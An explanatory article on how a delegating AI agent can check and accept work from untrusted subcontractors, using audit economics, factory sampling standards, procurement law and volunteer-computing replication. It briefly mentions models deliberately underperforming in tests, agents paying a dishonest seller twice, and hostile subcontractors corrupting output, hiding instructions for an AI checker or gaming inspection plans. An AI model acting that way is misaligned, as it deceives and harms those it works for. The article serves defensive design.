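# How an AI agent should verify and accept work subcontracted to untrusted agents

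## The decisions a delegating agent faces

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a browser, a code editor and sometimes a payment account. It can hand part of its task to a subcontractor, which may be another agent, a commercial service or a person. The agent that hands out the work, judges the result and pays for it is the delegator. The delegator usually cannot watch the work happen, and it may know little about the subcontractor beyond a name, a price and a description that the subcontractor wrote.

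In what economists call the principal–agent problem, one party acts for another but has its own interests and knows things the other does not. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that most current AI agents have no hidden agenda against their users, although some models have deliberately underperformed in controlled tests. They expect this to change once agents work for many people and companies whose aims the delegator does not know.

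*Work Agents* (2026), a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues, notes that people already give agents assignments that run for several days. Hiring between agents is newer. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced a marketplace where agents hire and pay each other, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). RentAHuman, a website through which agents hire people for errands such as inspecting a storefront, advertises more than 787,000 profiles, a self-reported figure that doesn't show how many jobs have been completed.

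*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counts 386,665 registered agent identities, and 11.64 million payments in 30 days through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a single web request. But *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments over 280 days on one blockchain, Base, and found that about 85% were circular or stayed within groups of linked wallets. The payments totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. Between $187,861 and $20.3 million of that was independent trade, a range too wide to support a firm conclusion. x402 is also mainly used to buy data, computing power and similar services by the request, so even the independent trade is weak evidence about agents that hire other agents for a whole job.

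AI agents' ability to spend money usefully is more developed than the market in which they would hire one another. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark that gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing power and data for a machine-learning task. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, gained 45.4 points with $10 and 58.8 with $200, compared with 56 and 66.1 for a human researcher. Clark takes this as a sign that AI systems will subcontract work to one another. This is a forecast, because the agents in the benchmark bought computing power and data, not work from other agents.

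### One job from specification to record

Suppose a delegator has 1,000 scanned invoices to turn into rows of a table, and a subcontractor offers to do it for $200. Doing the work honestly would cost the subcontractor $120, while running the scans through a poor model would cost it $20. The delegator can check one record against its scan for $0.50, and loses $10 for each wrong record it accepts.

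The delegator first has to decide whether to hand the work out at all. Tomašev and colleagues point out that for a small enough task, negotiation, contracting and verification cost more than the task is worth. Checking a single invoice at this price, $0.20, costs more than buying it.

If the job goes ahead, the two sides agree on a specification, a written statement of what the deliverable (here, the table) must satisfy. It might require that every amount match its scan and that the subcontractor mark illegible fields instead of guessing. Without the rule about guessing, the delegator has no good grounds to refuse a table full of plausible guesses. Tomašev and colleagues also propose deciding at this point how the delegator will check the result, and splitting any task whose result can't be checked into smaller pieces until each piece can be.

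After the subcontractor delivers, the delegator looks for evidence that the job is done. A message from the subcontractor saying so is poor evidence. Xu and colleagues give the example of AndroidWorld, a test for agents that operate phones, in which a messaging task counts as complete only if the intended message appears in the phone's message database.

Acceptance is the decision to treat the deliverable as meeting the specification, and it normally releases payment. The delegator can get it wrong by accepting defective work (false acceptance) or by refusing work that meets the specification (false rejection). Reducing one tends to increase the other. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the payment and contract systems that agents use, had language models judge 120 answers to user requests, of which human raters had scored 48 as good enough and 72 as too poor. They counted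 how each model in one family, Qwen, erred:

| Model | Poor answers approved (of 72) | Good answers held back (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The 9B model makes far fewer mistakes in total than the 2B model, 38 against 61, but the 2B model is much less likely to reject good work. All but the last of these models are small, and a helpfulness score only loosely resembles a contract, so these rates should not be applied to other work. For the invoices, a false acceptance costs the delegator $10 per wrong record. A false rejection costs the subcontractor the $120 it spent, and the delegator has to look for another subcontractor.

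A sound verdict on the work does little good unless payment depends on it. Sun and colleagues found repeated failures in which a payment program runs correctly but releases money on an approval that has little to do with the quality of the work. Escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the work is accepted or refused, does not fix this if the approval still has little to do with quality.

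Payment decisions also depend on the delegator's own competence. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 purchasing tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. An agent can avoid this mistake by checking its past receipts. Three models (Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) passed all but one of their 80 tasks without a payment or budget error, though Gemini and Fable each accepted one wrong delivery. The sums were tiny, each model attempted each task once, and the authors' company operates the gateway that served the models. However, the differences between models are too large to attribute to chance.

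The delegator's last decision is what to add to the subcontractor's record. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegator sign a statement that the subcontractor completed the task to the agreed specification, and that this statement become part of the subcontractor's public reputation. Some work has latent defects, which a reasonable inspection at delivery would have missed and which usually surface after the subcontractor has been paid. For these, they propose lowering the subcontractor's reputation even after the period for disputes has closed.

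### Incapable, cutting costs or hostile

Suppose the delegating agent does a spot check, fully checking a randomly chosen part of the table, and finds errors. Three quite different kinds of subcontractor could have sent it.

An incapable subcontractor tries to do the work but fails, perhaps because its model misreads handwriting. Its errors occur where the work is hard, regardless of where the delegator will check, so a random sample gives a fair estimate of the table's quality. A trial batch before hiring can also reveal the problem. The remedy is to find a better subcontractor.

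A subcontractor that cuts costs could have done the job properly but chose the $20 model, because it then keeps $180 of the fee instead of $80. Economists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a policyholder who does not bear the full cost of an accident may take less care. In subcontracting, the subcontractor chooses how much effort to make, and the delegator can't see that choice but bears its consequences. A trial batch is nearly useless here, since the subcontractor can run the good model on the trial and the cheap one afterwards. The delegator needs unannounced checks, with a penalty for failing them.

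A hostile subcontractor pursues a goal outside the contract. Tomašev and colleagues note that it may steal the data it receives, subtly corrupt the result, plant a hidden weakness in work that otherwise functions, or hide instructions in the deliverable to mislead an AI checker. With the invoices, it might transcribe 999 records correctly and change the bank account number in the last one. Or it might deliver a perfect table and sell copies of the invoices, which no inspection of the table would reveal. The delegator therefore has to limit what it hands over, check every field where a wrong value could do serious damage, and keep its checker from treating the deliverable as instructions.

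The delegator rarely learns whether a bad result came from incompetence or malice. Tomašev and colleagues write that the opacity of work between agents obscures the line between the two. For example, a wrong account number looks the same whether a model misread a digit or someone changed it on purpose.

### Checking to catch errors

Take the quality of the table as fixed and ask when a check pays for itself. If a share *p* of the records is wrong, checking one record costs $0.50 and saves $10 with probability *p*. The check is worth making when

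*p* × $10 > $0.50, that is, when *p* > 5%.

At an error rate of 2%, the table contains 20 wrong records that will cost $200. Checking all 1,000 records costs $500, so the delegator is better off accepting the table unchecked. At 10%, the errors would cost $1,000, so the check is worth its $500 cost. The rule assumes that a check always finds the error and that correcting it is free. If a check finds only four errors in five, the break-even error rate rises from 5% to 6.25%.

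Checking every record here costs two and a half times the fee, so a delegator that expects to need full checking should probably not buy work of this quality. The threshold applies to each record separately. If one in eight records from smudged scans is wrong and records from clean scans almost never are, the delegator should check those from smudged scans and accept the rest.

### Checking to deter

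The second rule assumes that the subcontractor chooses the quality of its work, and sets how often the delegator must audit to make honest work the better choice. Suppose the delegator audits a batch with probability *a*, and an audit detects low-quality work with probability *d*. A subcontractor caught this way loses the $200 fee and its stake *S*, the money it deposited in advance.

Honest work earns $200 − $120 = $80. Cheap work earns $200 − $20 = $180, less an expected penalty of *a* × *d* × ($200 + *S*). Honesty pays at least as well when

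*a* × *d* × ($200 + *S*) ≥ $100,

where $100 is what cheating saves. If audits detect cheap work 99% of the time and there is no stake, the delegator must audit about 51% of batches. A $200 stake brings that down to about 25%.

An audit doesn't have to cover the whole table. If the cheap model gets one record in ten wrong, a random sample of 44 has a 99% chance of containing at least one error, and checking it costs $22. Auditing half of all batches this way costs the delegator about $11 a batch on average, compared with $500 to check everything. Deterrence is attractive because it keeps the work good even though most of it is never checked.

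Deterrence through random audits depends on conditions that a real delegator can fail to meet. The subcontractor has to know the audit rate, believe it, and be unable to guess which batches the delegator will pick. The delegator also has to keep auditing when the audits find nothing, even though they look more pointless the better the threat works.

False rejections also weaken the threat, because they punish honest subcontractors too. Suppose honest work has an error in one record in a hundred and the delegator refuses any batch whose sample contains a single error. If it samples 44 records, it will reject honest work about 36% of the time. Honest and cheap work now have closer risks of rejection, so the required audit rate without a stake climbs from 51% to about 79%. At that rate the honest subcontractor's expected profit drops from $80 to about $24, and it may well stop bidding. Inspectors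 of manufactured goods use sampling plans largely to set how many errors a sample may contain.

The same arithmetic applies to anyone who can be bribed. Sun and colleagues derive a matching rule for evaluators, whose verdicts release money from escrow. If release takes *t* approvals and each false approval has a probability *q* of costing the evaluator its deposit, bribing evaluators for a gain *g* is unprofitable once the deposit exceeds *g*/(*tq*). They add that subjective work may provide no evidence for penalising anyone. In that case *q* is zero and no deposit is large enough to deter bribery.

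Deterrence doesn't help when a subcontractor is incapable. The derivation compares two options, and an incapable subcontractor has only one because it is already doing its best. Doubling the stake makes failure more expensive for it but leaves the table unchanged. A subcontractor that knows its own weakness might decline a job with a heavy stake, which would help the delegator, but Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

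Random audits backed by a stake also do little to deter an attacker who can profit outside the contract. Suppose the altered account number diverts a $50,000 payment. If the delegator checks 44 random records in every batch of 1,000, it has a 4.4% chance of picking the altered one, and with a $200 stake the expected penalty is $17.60. The stake would have to exceed $1.1 million, on a $200 job, to make the fraud unprofitable. Comparing all 1,000 account numbers with a list of accounts the buyer already knows takes almost no effort and catches the fraud.

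### How much checking a task needs

Tomašev and colleagues describe tasks by eleven characteristics, four of which matter most in deciding how much to check. One is the cost of verification. If checking an invoice record cost one cent instead of fifty, the 5% threshold would fall to 0.1%, and the delegator might as well check every record. Mathematical proofs and code with good tests cost relatively little to check, while open-ended research costs much more. Once a check costs as much as the error it would find, checking to catch errors never saves money.

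Work is also hard to verify when success is a matter of preference, as in Tomašev and colleagues' example of a compelling logo. An audit has no fact to check, so the deterrence rule no longer has a basis, and a dishonest delegator can refuse good work as easily as a dishonest subcontractor can defend bad work. Such jobs usually need a person to say what they want, more than once, while the work is in progress.

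The delegator's possible loss affects the rule for catching errors but not the rule for deterrence. If a wrong record cost $1,000 instead of $10, checking to catch errors would be worthwhile at an error rate of only 0.05%. The deterrence rule would stay the same because it depends on the subcontractor's saving and penalty. A delegator with a lot to lose can therefore audit often enough to deter cost-cutting but far too rarely to catch enough of the remaining errors.

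When the delegator has to check the work depends on whether mistakes can be reversed. It can correct a wrong row in a table next week, but it may never recover a payment to the wrong account, and a refund of the $200 fee would cover only a small part of that loss. For failures in irreversible, critical tasks, Tomašev and colleagues recommend that the agent stop at once or escalate the decision to a human. The invoice job is reversible only until someone acts on the table. If the delegator uses the table in that evening's payment run, it needs to check the account numbers before the run starts, whatever the audit rate for the rest of the data.

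## Government and factory inspection of delivered goods

Manufacturers and governments receive goods in quantities too large to check piece by piece. Since the 1920s, many have used acceptance sampling, in which they inspect a random sample and accept or refuse the whole delivery based on the results. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out much of the mathematics at Bell Telephone Laboratories for inspecting telephone equipment.

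A sampling plan needs three numbers. The lot size is the number of items the buyer accepts or refuses together, here the 1,000 invoice records. The sample size is how many of them the buyer checks. The acceptance number is the most errors the sample can contain for the lot to pass. Suppose the delegator checks 80 records, for $40, and accepts the table if at most two are wrong.

If the subcontractor's process gets a share *p* of records wrong, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors in a sample of *n* is

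C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* records out of *n*. The chance of acceptance is the sum of this for zero, one and two errors. At an error rate of 1%, the three terms are 45%, 36% and 14%, so the table passes about 95% of the time. At 5% it passes about 23% of the time, and at 10% about 1%. Statisticians call the full set of these values, plotted against the error rate, the operating characteristic curve.

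The chance of acceptance falls gradually as the error rate rises. A table with 3% errors passes 57% of the time. Dodge and Romig therefore chose an error rate that the buyer wanted to reject and looked for plans that would accept a lot with that rate at most 10% of the time. For the 80-record plan, that rate is about 6.5%. To limit the chance of accepting a table with 5% errors to 10%, the delegator would have to check 105 records.

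Checking 80 records and tolerating two errors, instead of checking 44 and refusing the batch over one, raises an honest subcontractor's expected profit from about $24 to about $75. It also cuts the audit rate needed to deter cheating without a stake from 79% to about 53%. The additional checking costs roughly $4 per batch.

Dodge and Romig also considered a buyer who checks every item in a refused lot and corrects the errors. Very bad lots then do little harm, because the sample nearly always catches them. The worst case is a moderate error rate of about 3%, at which an average of 16 wrong records per thousand get through. Securing that ceiling for the invoices would cost the delegator about $239 a batch in checks to avoid $143 of losses, so it should send a refused table back instead.

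Their work fed into the US military's inspection tables, which became MIL-STD-105 in 1950. The Defense Department cancelled that standard in 1995, but the American Society for Quality's Z1.4 continues it for civilian use. Its international counterpart is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), which replaced a 1999 edition. In inspection by attributes, the inspector counts errors but does not measure their size.

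A buyer using these tables starts by choosing an acceptance quality limit (AQL), which ISO describes as the highest acceptable average percentage of defective items. For a lot of 501 to 1,200 items and an AQL of 1%, the 1999 tables give the plan above at the ordinary inspection level. The AQL mostly protects the supplier, since lots at that quality usually pass. ISO describes the purpose as putting "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer to keep its average at least that good, while limiting the buyer's risk of accepting an occasional poor lot.

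### One error placed on purpose

The larger sample barely helps catch a single altered bank account number, because it has only an 8% chance of including any particular record. Even if it includes the altered one, a single error is within the acceptance number, so the table passes once the delegator has corrected that record. A 95% chance of including it would require 950 checks.

The delegator can instead check every one of the most valuable records. If 30 of the invoices are for more than $5,000, checking them costs $15, and the delegator then draws the random sample from the other 970. The 1999 edition of the ISO standard similarly lets the buyer inspect every item for critical defects and refuse the lot if it finds one.

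### Tightening and relaxing inspection

A buyer who receives many lots can use earlier results to decide how closely to inspect the next one. The 1999 edition of the ISO standard has numerical rules for this, and ISO's list of main changes for 2026 includes no revision of them.

Inspection starts at the normal level. If the buyer refuses two of any five or fewer consecutive lots, it moves to tightened inspection, which in the invoice case means still checking 80 records but allowing at most one error. After accepting five lots in a row, the buyer returns to normal inspection. If it refuses five lots in total while inspection stays tightened, it stops accepting lots based on samples until the supplier has improved its process. A subcontractor with a 1% error rate has about a 2% chance of triggering tightened inspection in its first five lots, compared with about 99% for one with a 5% error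 rate.

A subcontractor takes longer to earn reduced inspection. In the invoice case, each batch with at most one error in the sample adds three points to a score, and any worse result resets the score to zero. At 30 points, which takes ten good batches in a row, the buyer may cut the sample to 32 records and the cost from $40 to $16, provided production is steady. Normal inspection resumes if the buyer refuses a single batch. A subcontractor with an error rate of exactly 1% has only a 12% chance that any given ten batches in a row will all score points, while one with a rate of 0.5% has a 53% chance.

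The 2026 edition adds a route to skip-lot inspection, in which the buyer leaves randomly chosen lots uninspected. ISO requires, among other conditions, that both the producer and the product qualify first.

The US military went in a different direction. MIL-STD-1916, which the Defense Department issued in 1996, has attribute sampling plans that all use an acceptance number of zero, so one defective item in the sample is enough to withhold acceptance of the lot. An acceptance number of two can look like permission to ship defects, which is hard to defend when the product is ammunition. Zero-acceptance plans can also use smaller samples. Checking 35 invoice records and accepting only a clean sample gives the same 10% chance of passing a table with 6.5% errors, for $17.50 instead of $40. The disadvantage is how often such a plan refuses good work. The table gives the chance that a batch passes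 each plan:

| Records wrong | Normal: check 80, accept up to 2 errors | Tightened: check 80, accept up to 1 | Reduced: check 32, accept up to 1 | Zero-acceptance: check 35, accept 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 94% | 99% | 84% |
| 1% | 95% | 81% | 96% | 70% |
| 2% | 78% | 52% | 87% | 49% |
| 5% | 23% | 9% | 52% | 17% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 16% | 3% |

A zero-acceptance plan suits work where an honest subcontractor can reach almost zero defects, such as copying files or filling a field from a fixed list. For transcription, where even careful work has a few errors, it would reject three in ten good batches.

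### Who inspects what the US government buys

A buyer can use sampling to judge whether a lot is good enough. The contract determines who inspects the goods and what happens if the buyer rejects them. The US government's rules on inspection and rejection are in Part 46 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing.

The FAR is being rewritten. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that nearly all agencies have adopted the new model texts as temporary deviations while formal rulemaking continues. Part 46 was in neither the September round of proposed rules nor the June round listed in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). Agencies therefore mostly work from the model text, *FAR Overhaul*, though the older codified version is still published.

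Under the model text, the supplier does most of the inspecting. For commercial products and services, the government relies on the supplier's existing quality controls. It does the same for other purchases up to a threshold, currently $350,000 in most cases, unless the contracting officer (the official responsible for the contract) decides the government needs to test the goods itself. Larger purchases normally carry a standard inspection clause. For complex or critical items, the supplier must also meet a quality-management standard such as ISO 9001.

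When deciding whether to rely on the supplier, the contracting officer must weigh the nature and use of the goods, the possible losses, the cost of detailed inspection, and how likely the supplier is to replace defective work without a dispute. The simple break-even rule for checking omits the last factor. If a subcontractor promptly fixes any wrong record the delegator reports, and this cuts the loss per error from $10 to $4, the break-even error rate rises from 5% to 12.5%.

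*FAR Overhaul* also distinguishes simple items, which the buyer can judge with a simple test of the finished product, from complex ones, whose qualities are "not wholly visible in the end item". The buyer has to establish the quality of complex items step by step during production. An invoice table is a simple item, because the buyer can check all of it against the scans. A research report is complex, since a reader can't tell from the text whether the agent ran the experiment it describes. The delegator would need to see logs and intermediate results while the work is under way.

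When government inspectors have already examined goods at the factory, the rules avoid repeating the inspection, and the receiving office ordinarily checks only for quantity, damage in transit, and possible substitution or fraud. An agent can do the equivalent with very little computation by comparing the cryptographic hashes of the file it received and the file it tested.

The contracting officer may sometimes skip inspection at the factory and accept a certificate of conformance, a signed statement by the supplier that the goods meet the contract. This must be in the government's interest. It also requires either that a defect would cause only small losses or that the supplier's record suggests it would fix bad work without dispute. The government keeps its right to inspect. An AI agent's statement that it has finished the job would rarely qualify, since a new agent has no record and may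 be gone before the defect appears.

### Rejection, correction and a lower price

The standard clause for larger fixed-price purchases of goods is *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (2026), whose wording dates from 1996. It requires the supplier to inspect everything before offering it and to keep inspection records. The government may inspect at any time, including during manufacture, but doesn't have to. If it doesn't inspect, the supplier is still responsible and can't blame the government for failing to notice a problem.

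If the goods fail, the government may reject them or require correction. The supplier must then remove them or, if the contracting officer agrees, correct them in place at its own expense. It may also have to pay for reinspection. If it doesn't act promptly, the government can have someone else do the work and charge the supplier, or terminate the contract for default.

A supplier that offers rejected goods again must disclose the earlier rejection, because each new sample gives a bad lot another chance to pass. An invoice table with 5% errors has a 23% chance of passing the first inspection, and a 54% chance of passing at least one of three if the subcontractor keeps resubmitting it unchanged. A delegator should keep a fingerprint of every refused file and ask for a list of changes with any new version.

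*FAR Overhaul* requires the buyer to give reasons for a rejection and to send the notice promptly, because the law may treat silence as acceptance. The contracting officer must ordinarily let the supplier correct the work if the supplier can do so within the delivery schedule.

The government may still accept defective goods when they can't be corrected in time. The rules classify defects by their consequences. A critical defect is likely to create a hazard or stop a vital mission, a major one is likely to cause failure or make the goods much less usable, and a minor one has little effect on use. The contracting officer ordinarily has to reject goods with critical or major defects, but may accept them for reasons such as economy or urgency. Accepting them requires technical advice that the item is safe and will work, and the agreement of the office responsible for the technical requirements.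 The government must then get a lower price or something else of value.

For minor defects, the office administering the contract can usually decide alone whether to accept the work. It need not change the price unless the supplier's savings from the defective work exceed the cost of processing the change. The government can also accept work conditionally if the supplier promises to finish or correct it by a set date. It then generally withholds at least enough money to pay for the remaining work, including profit.

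A price cut works when the defect is cheap to fix. If every date in the invoice table is in the wrong format, the delegator can convert the column in seconds and deduct a few dollars. A price cut works badly for scattered errors, which are expensive to find. If the sample contains four wrong records, the whole table probably has about 50. Leaving them in would cost the delegator $500, and finding them would mean checking the other 920 records for $460. Even a full refund of the $200 fee would not cover either amount, so the delegator should refuse the table.

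### Why acceptance is final

Under the standard clause, the government's acceptance of goods is conclusive except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or as the contract otherwise provides. Because acceptance is final, the supplier knows when it can count on its money, and the buyer has a reason to inspect properly. Finality also avoids disputes about who caused a fault, since the buyer takes ownership on acceptance and then starts using the goods. The named exceptions cover cases where inspection failed because the defect was hidden or the supplier's conduct misled the buyer. A gross mistake amounting to fraud is an error so serious that the law treats it like fraud even though nobody meant to deceive, perhaps a certificate stating that the supplier tested goods it never tested.

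If an exception applies, *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* lets the government demand correction or replacement at no extra cost, or repayment of a fair part of the price.

Sampling makes it hard to say which defects are latent. The delegator could easily have found any single wrong invoice record for $0.50. But a reasonable inspection may require checking only 80 of the 1,000 records, in which case errors in the other 920 look latent. To settle this in advance, the delegator can state in the specification that acceptance rests on a sample and that the subcontractor remains liable for errors found within, say, 60 days.

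Such a term is a warranty, which gives the buyer the right to have defects fixed after acceptance. *FAR Overhaul* treats warranties as optional, because suppliers charge for them and a buyer that cannot trace and report defects gets little from them. For the invoices, a warranty could replace much of the inspection. If the subcontractor must pay $10 for each wrong record found, and all of them are found, honest work with 1% errors would cost it an extra $100, so it would raise its price to about $300. A subcontractor using the cheap model, with 10% errors, would owe $1,000 and could not profit at that price. This only works if the subcontractor can still be found and has money to pay, which is much easier to arrange with a defense manufacturer than with an anonymous agent.

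### Rejection, cure and revocation in private sales

Private sales of goods in the United States fall under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which every state except Louisiana has adopted. By default, if the goods fail to conform to the contract in any respect, the buyer may reject all of them, accept all of them, or accept some commercial units and reject the rest (section 2-601). If the contract calls for delivery in installments, however, the buyer may generally reject an installment only if the defect substantially impairs its value and the seller can't cure it.

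A buyer that wants to reject goods must do so within a reasonable time and tell the seller. A buyer that doesn't name a defect may lose the right to rely on it if a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect and the seller could have fixed it.

Section 2-508 softens the strict rule by giving the seller a right to cure. If the delivery deadline hasn't passed, the seller can give notice and deliver conforming goods. After the deadline, the seller gets more time only if it had reasonable grounds to think the buyer would accept the original delivery. The federal rule also ties correction to the delivery schedule, but it leaves the decision to the contracting officer.

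After accepting goods, the buyer must pay the contract price, can no longer reject them, and has to prove any defect it complains of. It can sometimes revoke its acceptance under section 2-608, but only if the defect substantially impairs the value of the goods to the buyer, which is a higher bar than for rejection. The buyer must also have accepted the goods either reasonably believing the seller would cure the defect, or without knowing of the defect because it was hard to discover or the seller gave assurances. It must revoke within a reasonable time and before the goods change substantially for reasons other than the defect. A buyer that misses this chance can still claim damages if it gave timely notice of the defect.

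The UCC, like the federal clause, gives the buyer recourse for hidden defects after acceptance, but it also covers a defect the buyer knew about and expected the seller to fix. Under the federal clause, a buyer who knows of such a defect would do better to accept conditionally and hold back part of the payment.

Article 2 covers movable goods, but transcribing invoices is mainly a service. Courts usually apply general contract law to services, under which a buyer may owe the price, less damages, for substantially complete work. Agents that want Article 2's stricter rule, a period for cure, or a right of revocation should write it into their contract.

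### What changes when the supplier is an AI agent

ISO intends its sampling schemes for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and requires a separate scheme for each process. An AI subcontractor can change its process between batches by switching models, or its model provider can change the model without telling anyone. After such a change, earlier batches are weak evidence of the quality of later ones.

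Sampling is still useful when the subcontractor's process is unstable. The statistician Alexander Mood showed in 1943 that if every item has the same fixed, independent chance of being defective, the defects in a sample are statistically independent of those in the rest of the lot. A sample helps in judging a particular lot because lots differ. But an unstable process makes past results a less reliable basis for relaxing inspection. The delegator should return to normal inspection whenever the subcontractor changes its model, instructions or tools, and the contract should require the subcontractor to announce such changes. Since the delegator may have no way to confirm that every change is announced, it should be slow to reduce inspection at all.

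Errors by an AI model also tend to come in clusters. If the model misreads one utility company's layout, all 50 of that company's invoices may be wrong while the other 950 are right. Clustering doesn't change the odds of finding errors in a random sample, which depend only on how many records are wrong, but the first 80 rows may contain none of the bad invoices or all of them. If the three errors in a sample all come from the same company, the delegator can check that company's 50 invoices for $25 and probably repair the whole table.

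The problem is more serious when the checker shares the subcontractor's weaknesses. The calculations so far assume that a check always finds the error, but if the delegator checks the records with a model similar to the subcontractor's, it may misread the same smudged digits. If it misses half of the errors, a table with 5% errors looks like one with 2.5%, and its chance of passing rises from 23% to 68%. Taking a larger sample with the same checker would lower that chance but would still miss the kinds of error that both models make. The delegator needs a different kind of check, such as confirming that the line items on each invoice add up to its total.

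Factory sampling was not designed for a supplier that studies the plan and works around it. Such a subcontractor could deliver ten excellent batches, earn reduced inspection and then switch to worse work, since a table with 5% errors passes the reduced plan 52% of the time. The subcontractor could also learn which records the delegator tends to check and take care only with those. The delegator can prevent this by drawing the sample after delivery, using random numbers the subcontractor cannot predict. The delegator can also choose which records go into each batch, so that the subcontractor can't put the hardest ones in a batch it expects to go unchecked.

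## Volunteer computing: repeating work and planting known answers

The delegator can check an invoice record against its scan, but for many computing jobs the only general check is to do the work again. SETI@home had this problem. From 1999 to 2020, it split radio telescope recordings into small jobs and sent them to volunteers' home computers to search for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, later built BOINC, a platform that lets any scientific project use volunteers' computers. Anderson (2019) counted about 700,000 active devices and 30 projects on BOINC.

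*SETI@home* (2025) attributes wrong results to overheated or overclocked hardware, software bugs, and volunteers who hacked the system to get credit for jobs they had not done. People cheated even though credit was only a score on a public ranking. The New York Times reported in May 2001 that fewer than 1% of work units appeared to have been tampered with, but Anderson, who coordinated the project, estimated that catching cheaters had taken half of its resources in some months.

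Honest volunteers' computers also return wrong results. *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* (Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier study of input and output errors in which 35% of computers returned at least one wrong result, although the overall error rate was only 0.22%. Banning every computer that had made an error could have reduced the project's output by 40%. A single error is therefore weak evidence against a supplier.

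### Accepting a result when two computers agree

BOINC's basic method is replication. It sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if their outputs agree. If they differ, it sends the job to a third computer and keeps trying more computers until enough outputs match (a quorum) or it reaches a limit. Volunteers get credit only for results that pass, so a faked result normally earns nothing. Einstein@Home, which looks for pulsars and gravitational waves, used a quorum of three in its first year and two after that. According to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), the matching results must come from computers with different owners.

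Replication at least halves a project's useful computing power, but it can still cost less than checking. A second transcription of the invoices costs $0.20 per record and a check costs $0.50, but the delegator has to check only the records where the two transcriptions differ. If each subcontractor gets 5% of records wrong and they never make the same mistake, about 100 records will differ. The delegator spends $250 on the second transcription and the checks, and avoids $500 in losses. On these assumptions, a second transcription saves more than it costs when the error rate is above about 2.2%, while checking every record does so only when the rate is above 5%.

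Correct results don't always match exactly. Processors round numbers differently, and the differences build up over a long calculation. Each BOINC project can therefore supply a validator, a program that decides whether two outputs are close enough. *Einstein@Home all-sky search for periodic gravitational waves in LIGO S5 data* (2012) gives the rule for comparing two significance scores *a* and *b*:

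|*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*) < 0.12.

Scores of 10 and 12 match under this rule, while 10 and 13 do not. The validator marked about 0.045% of results invalid.

In some physical simulations, tiny rounding differences grow until two correct outputs differ widely. BOINC can then send all copies of a job to computers with the same type of processor and operating system, so that correct outputs are identical. But similar machines can share a fault. An agent comparing invoice tables only needs to put dates and amounts into one format first. Two research reports won't match word for word, and using the same model for both to make them more alike would also make their mistakes more alike.

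BOINC repeats less work for computers with a good record, a method called adaptive replication. The server counts how many results in a row each computer has had confirmed. Once the count passes a threshold, the server repeats only some of that computer's jobs, and the probability of a repeat falls toward zero as the count rises. Anderson reports that this cuts the total work from at least twice the minimum to nearly the minimum. The server keeps a separate count for each version of the program, because a computer may be reliable on its main processor but not on its graphics card.

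MilkyWay@home models the distribution of stars in our galaxy. According to *Fitting the density substructure of the stellar halo with MilkyWay@home* (2018), it repeats at least 10% of the work of even trusted users and adjusts the share according to their last ten jobs. It also repeats the work behind every result that would change the direction of its search, whoever sent it.

### Known-answer tasks and blacklists

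Replication works well when few results are wrong. Suppose a project accepts the majority answer from three workers, a share *f* of results is wrong, and all wrong results match, which is the worst case. The majority is wrong with probability

3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³.

If 1% of results are wrong, voting cuts the error rate to 0.03%. If 20% are wrong, it only cuts it to about 10%.

Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* compares voting with a method that adds less work. The project mixes in tasks whose answers it already knows or will check. When a worker fails one, the project discards all of that worker's results and blacklists the worker. If 10% of tasks are known-answer tasks, the total work rises by about 11%.

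A saboteur that falsifies 20% of its results has a 10% × 20% = 2% chance of being exposed on each task, so it survives 100 tasks with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If it survives, about 18 false results get through. Otherwise the project throws its work away and none do, so the average is 2.4 false results.

A more careful saboteur that falsified about 10% of its results would escape detection 37% of the time and get an average of 3.3 false results accepted. It could not do much better at this checking rate, even over thousands of tasks, because falsifying more results or staying longer would also make it more likely to be caught and have all its results rejected.

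A blacklist is much weaker if saboteurs can return under new names. Sarmenta shows that the error rate can then reach roughly *f*/(*ql*), where *f* is the share of workers who are saboteurs, *q* is the share of known-answer tasks and *l* is the number of tasks a saboteur does before leaving. With 20% saboteurs and 10% known-answer tasks, the error rate can reach about 2% if saboteurs stay for 100 tasks. If they leave after ten, it can reach 20%, so the blacklist offers no protection. SETI@home could cancel a cheater's account, but the cheater could open another. Requiring a long trial period or a deposit helps because each new name then takes time or money to establish.

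Blacklisting a worker for one failure is also too strict for transcription. If 100 of 1,000 invoices had known answers, an honest subcontractor with a 1% error rate would have a 63% chance of getting at least one of those 100 wrong. The delegator should allow a few errors, as factory sampling plans do.

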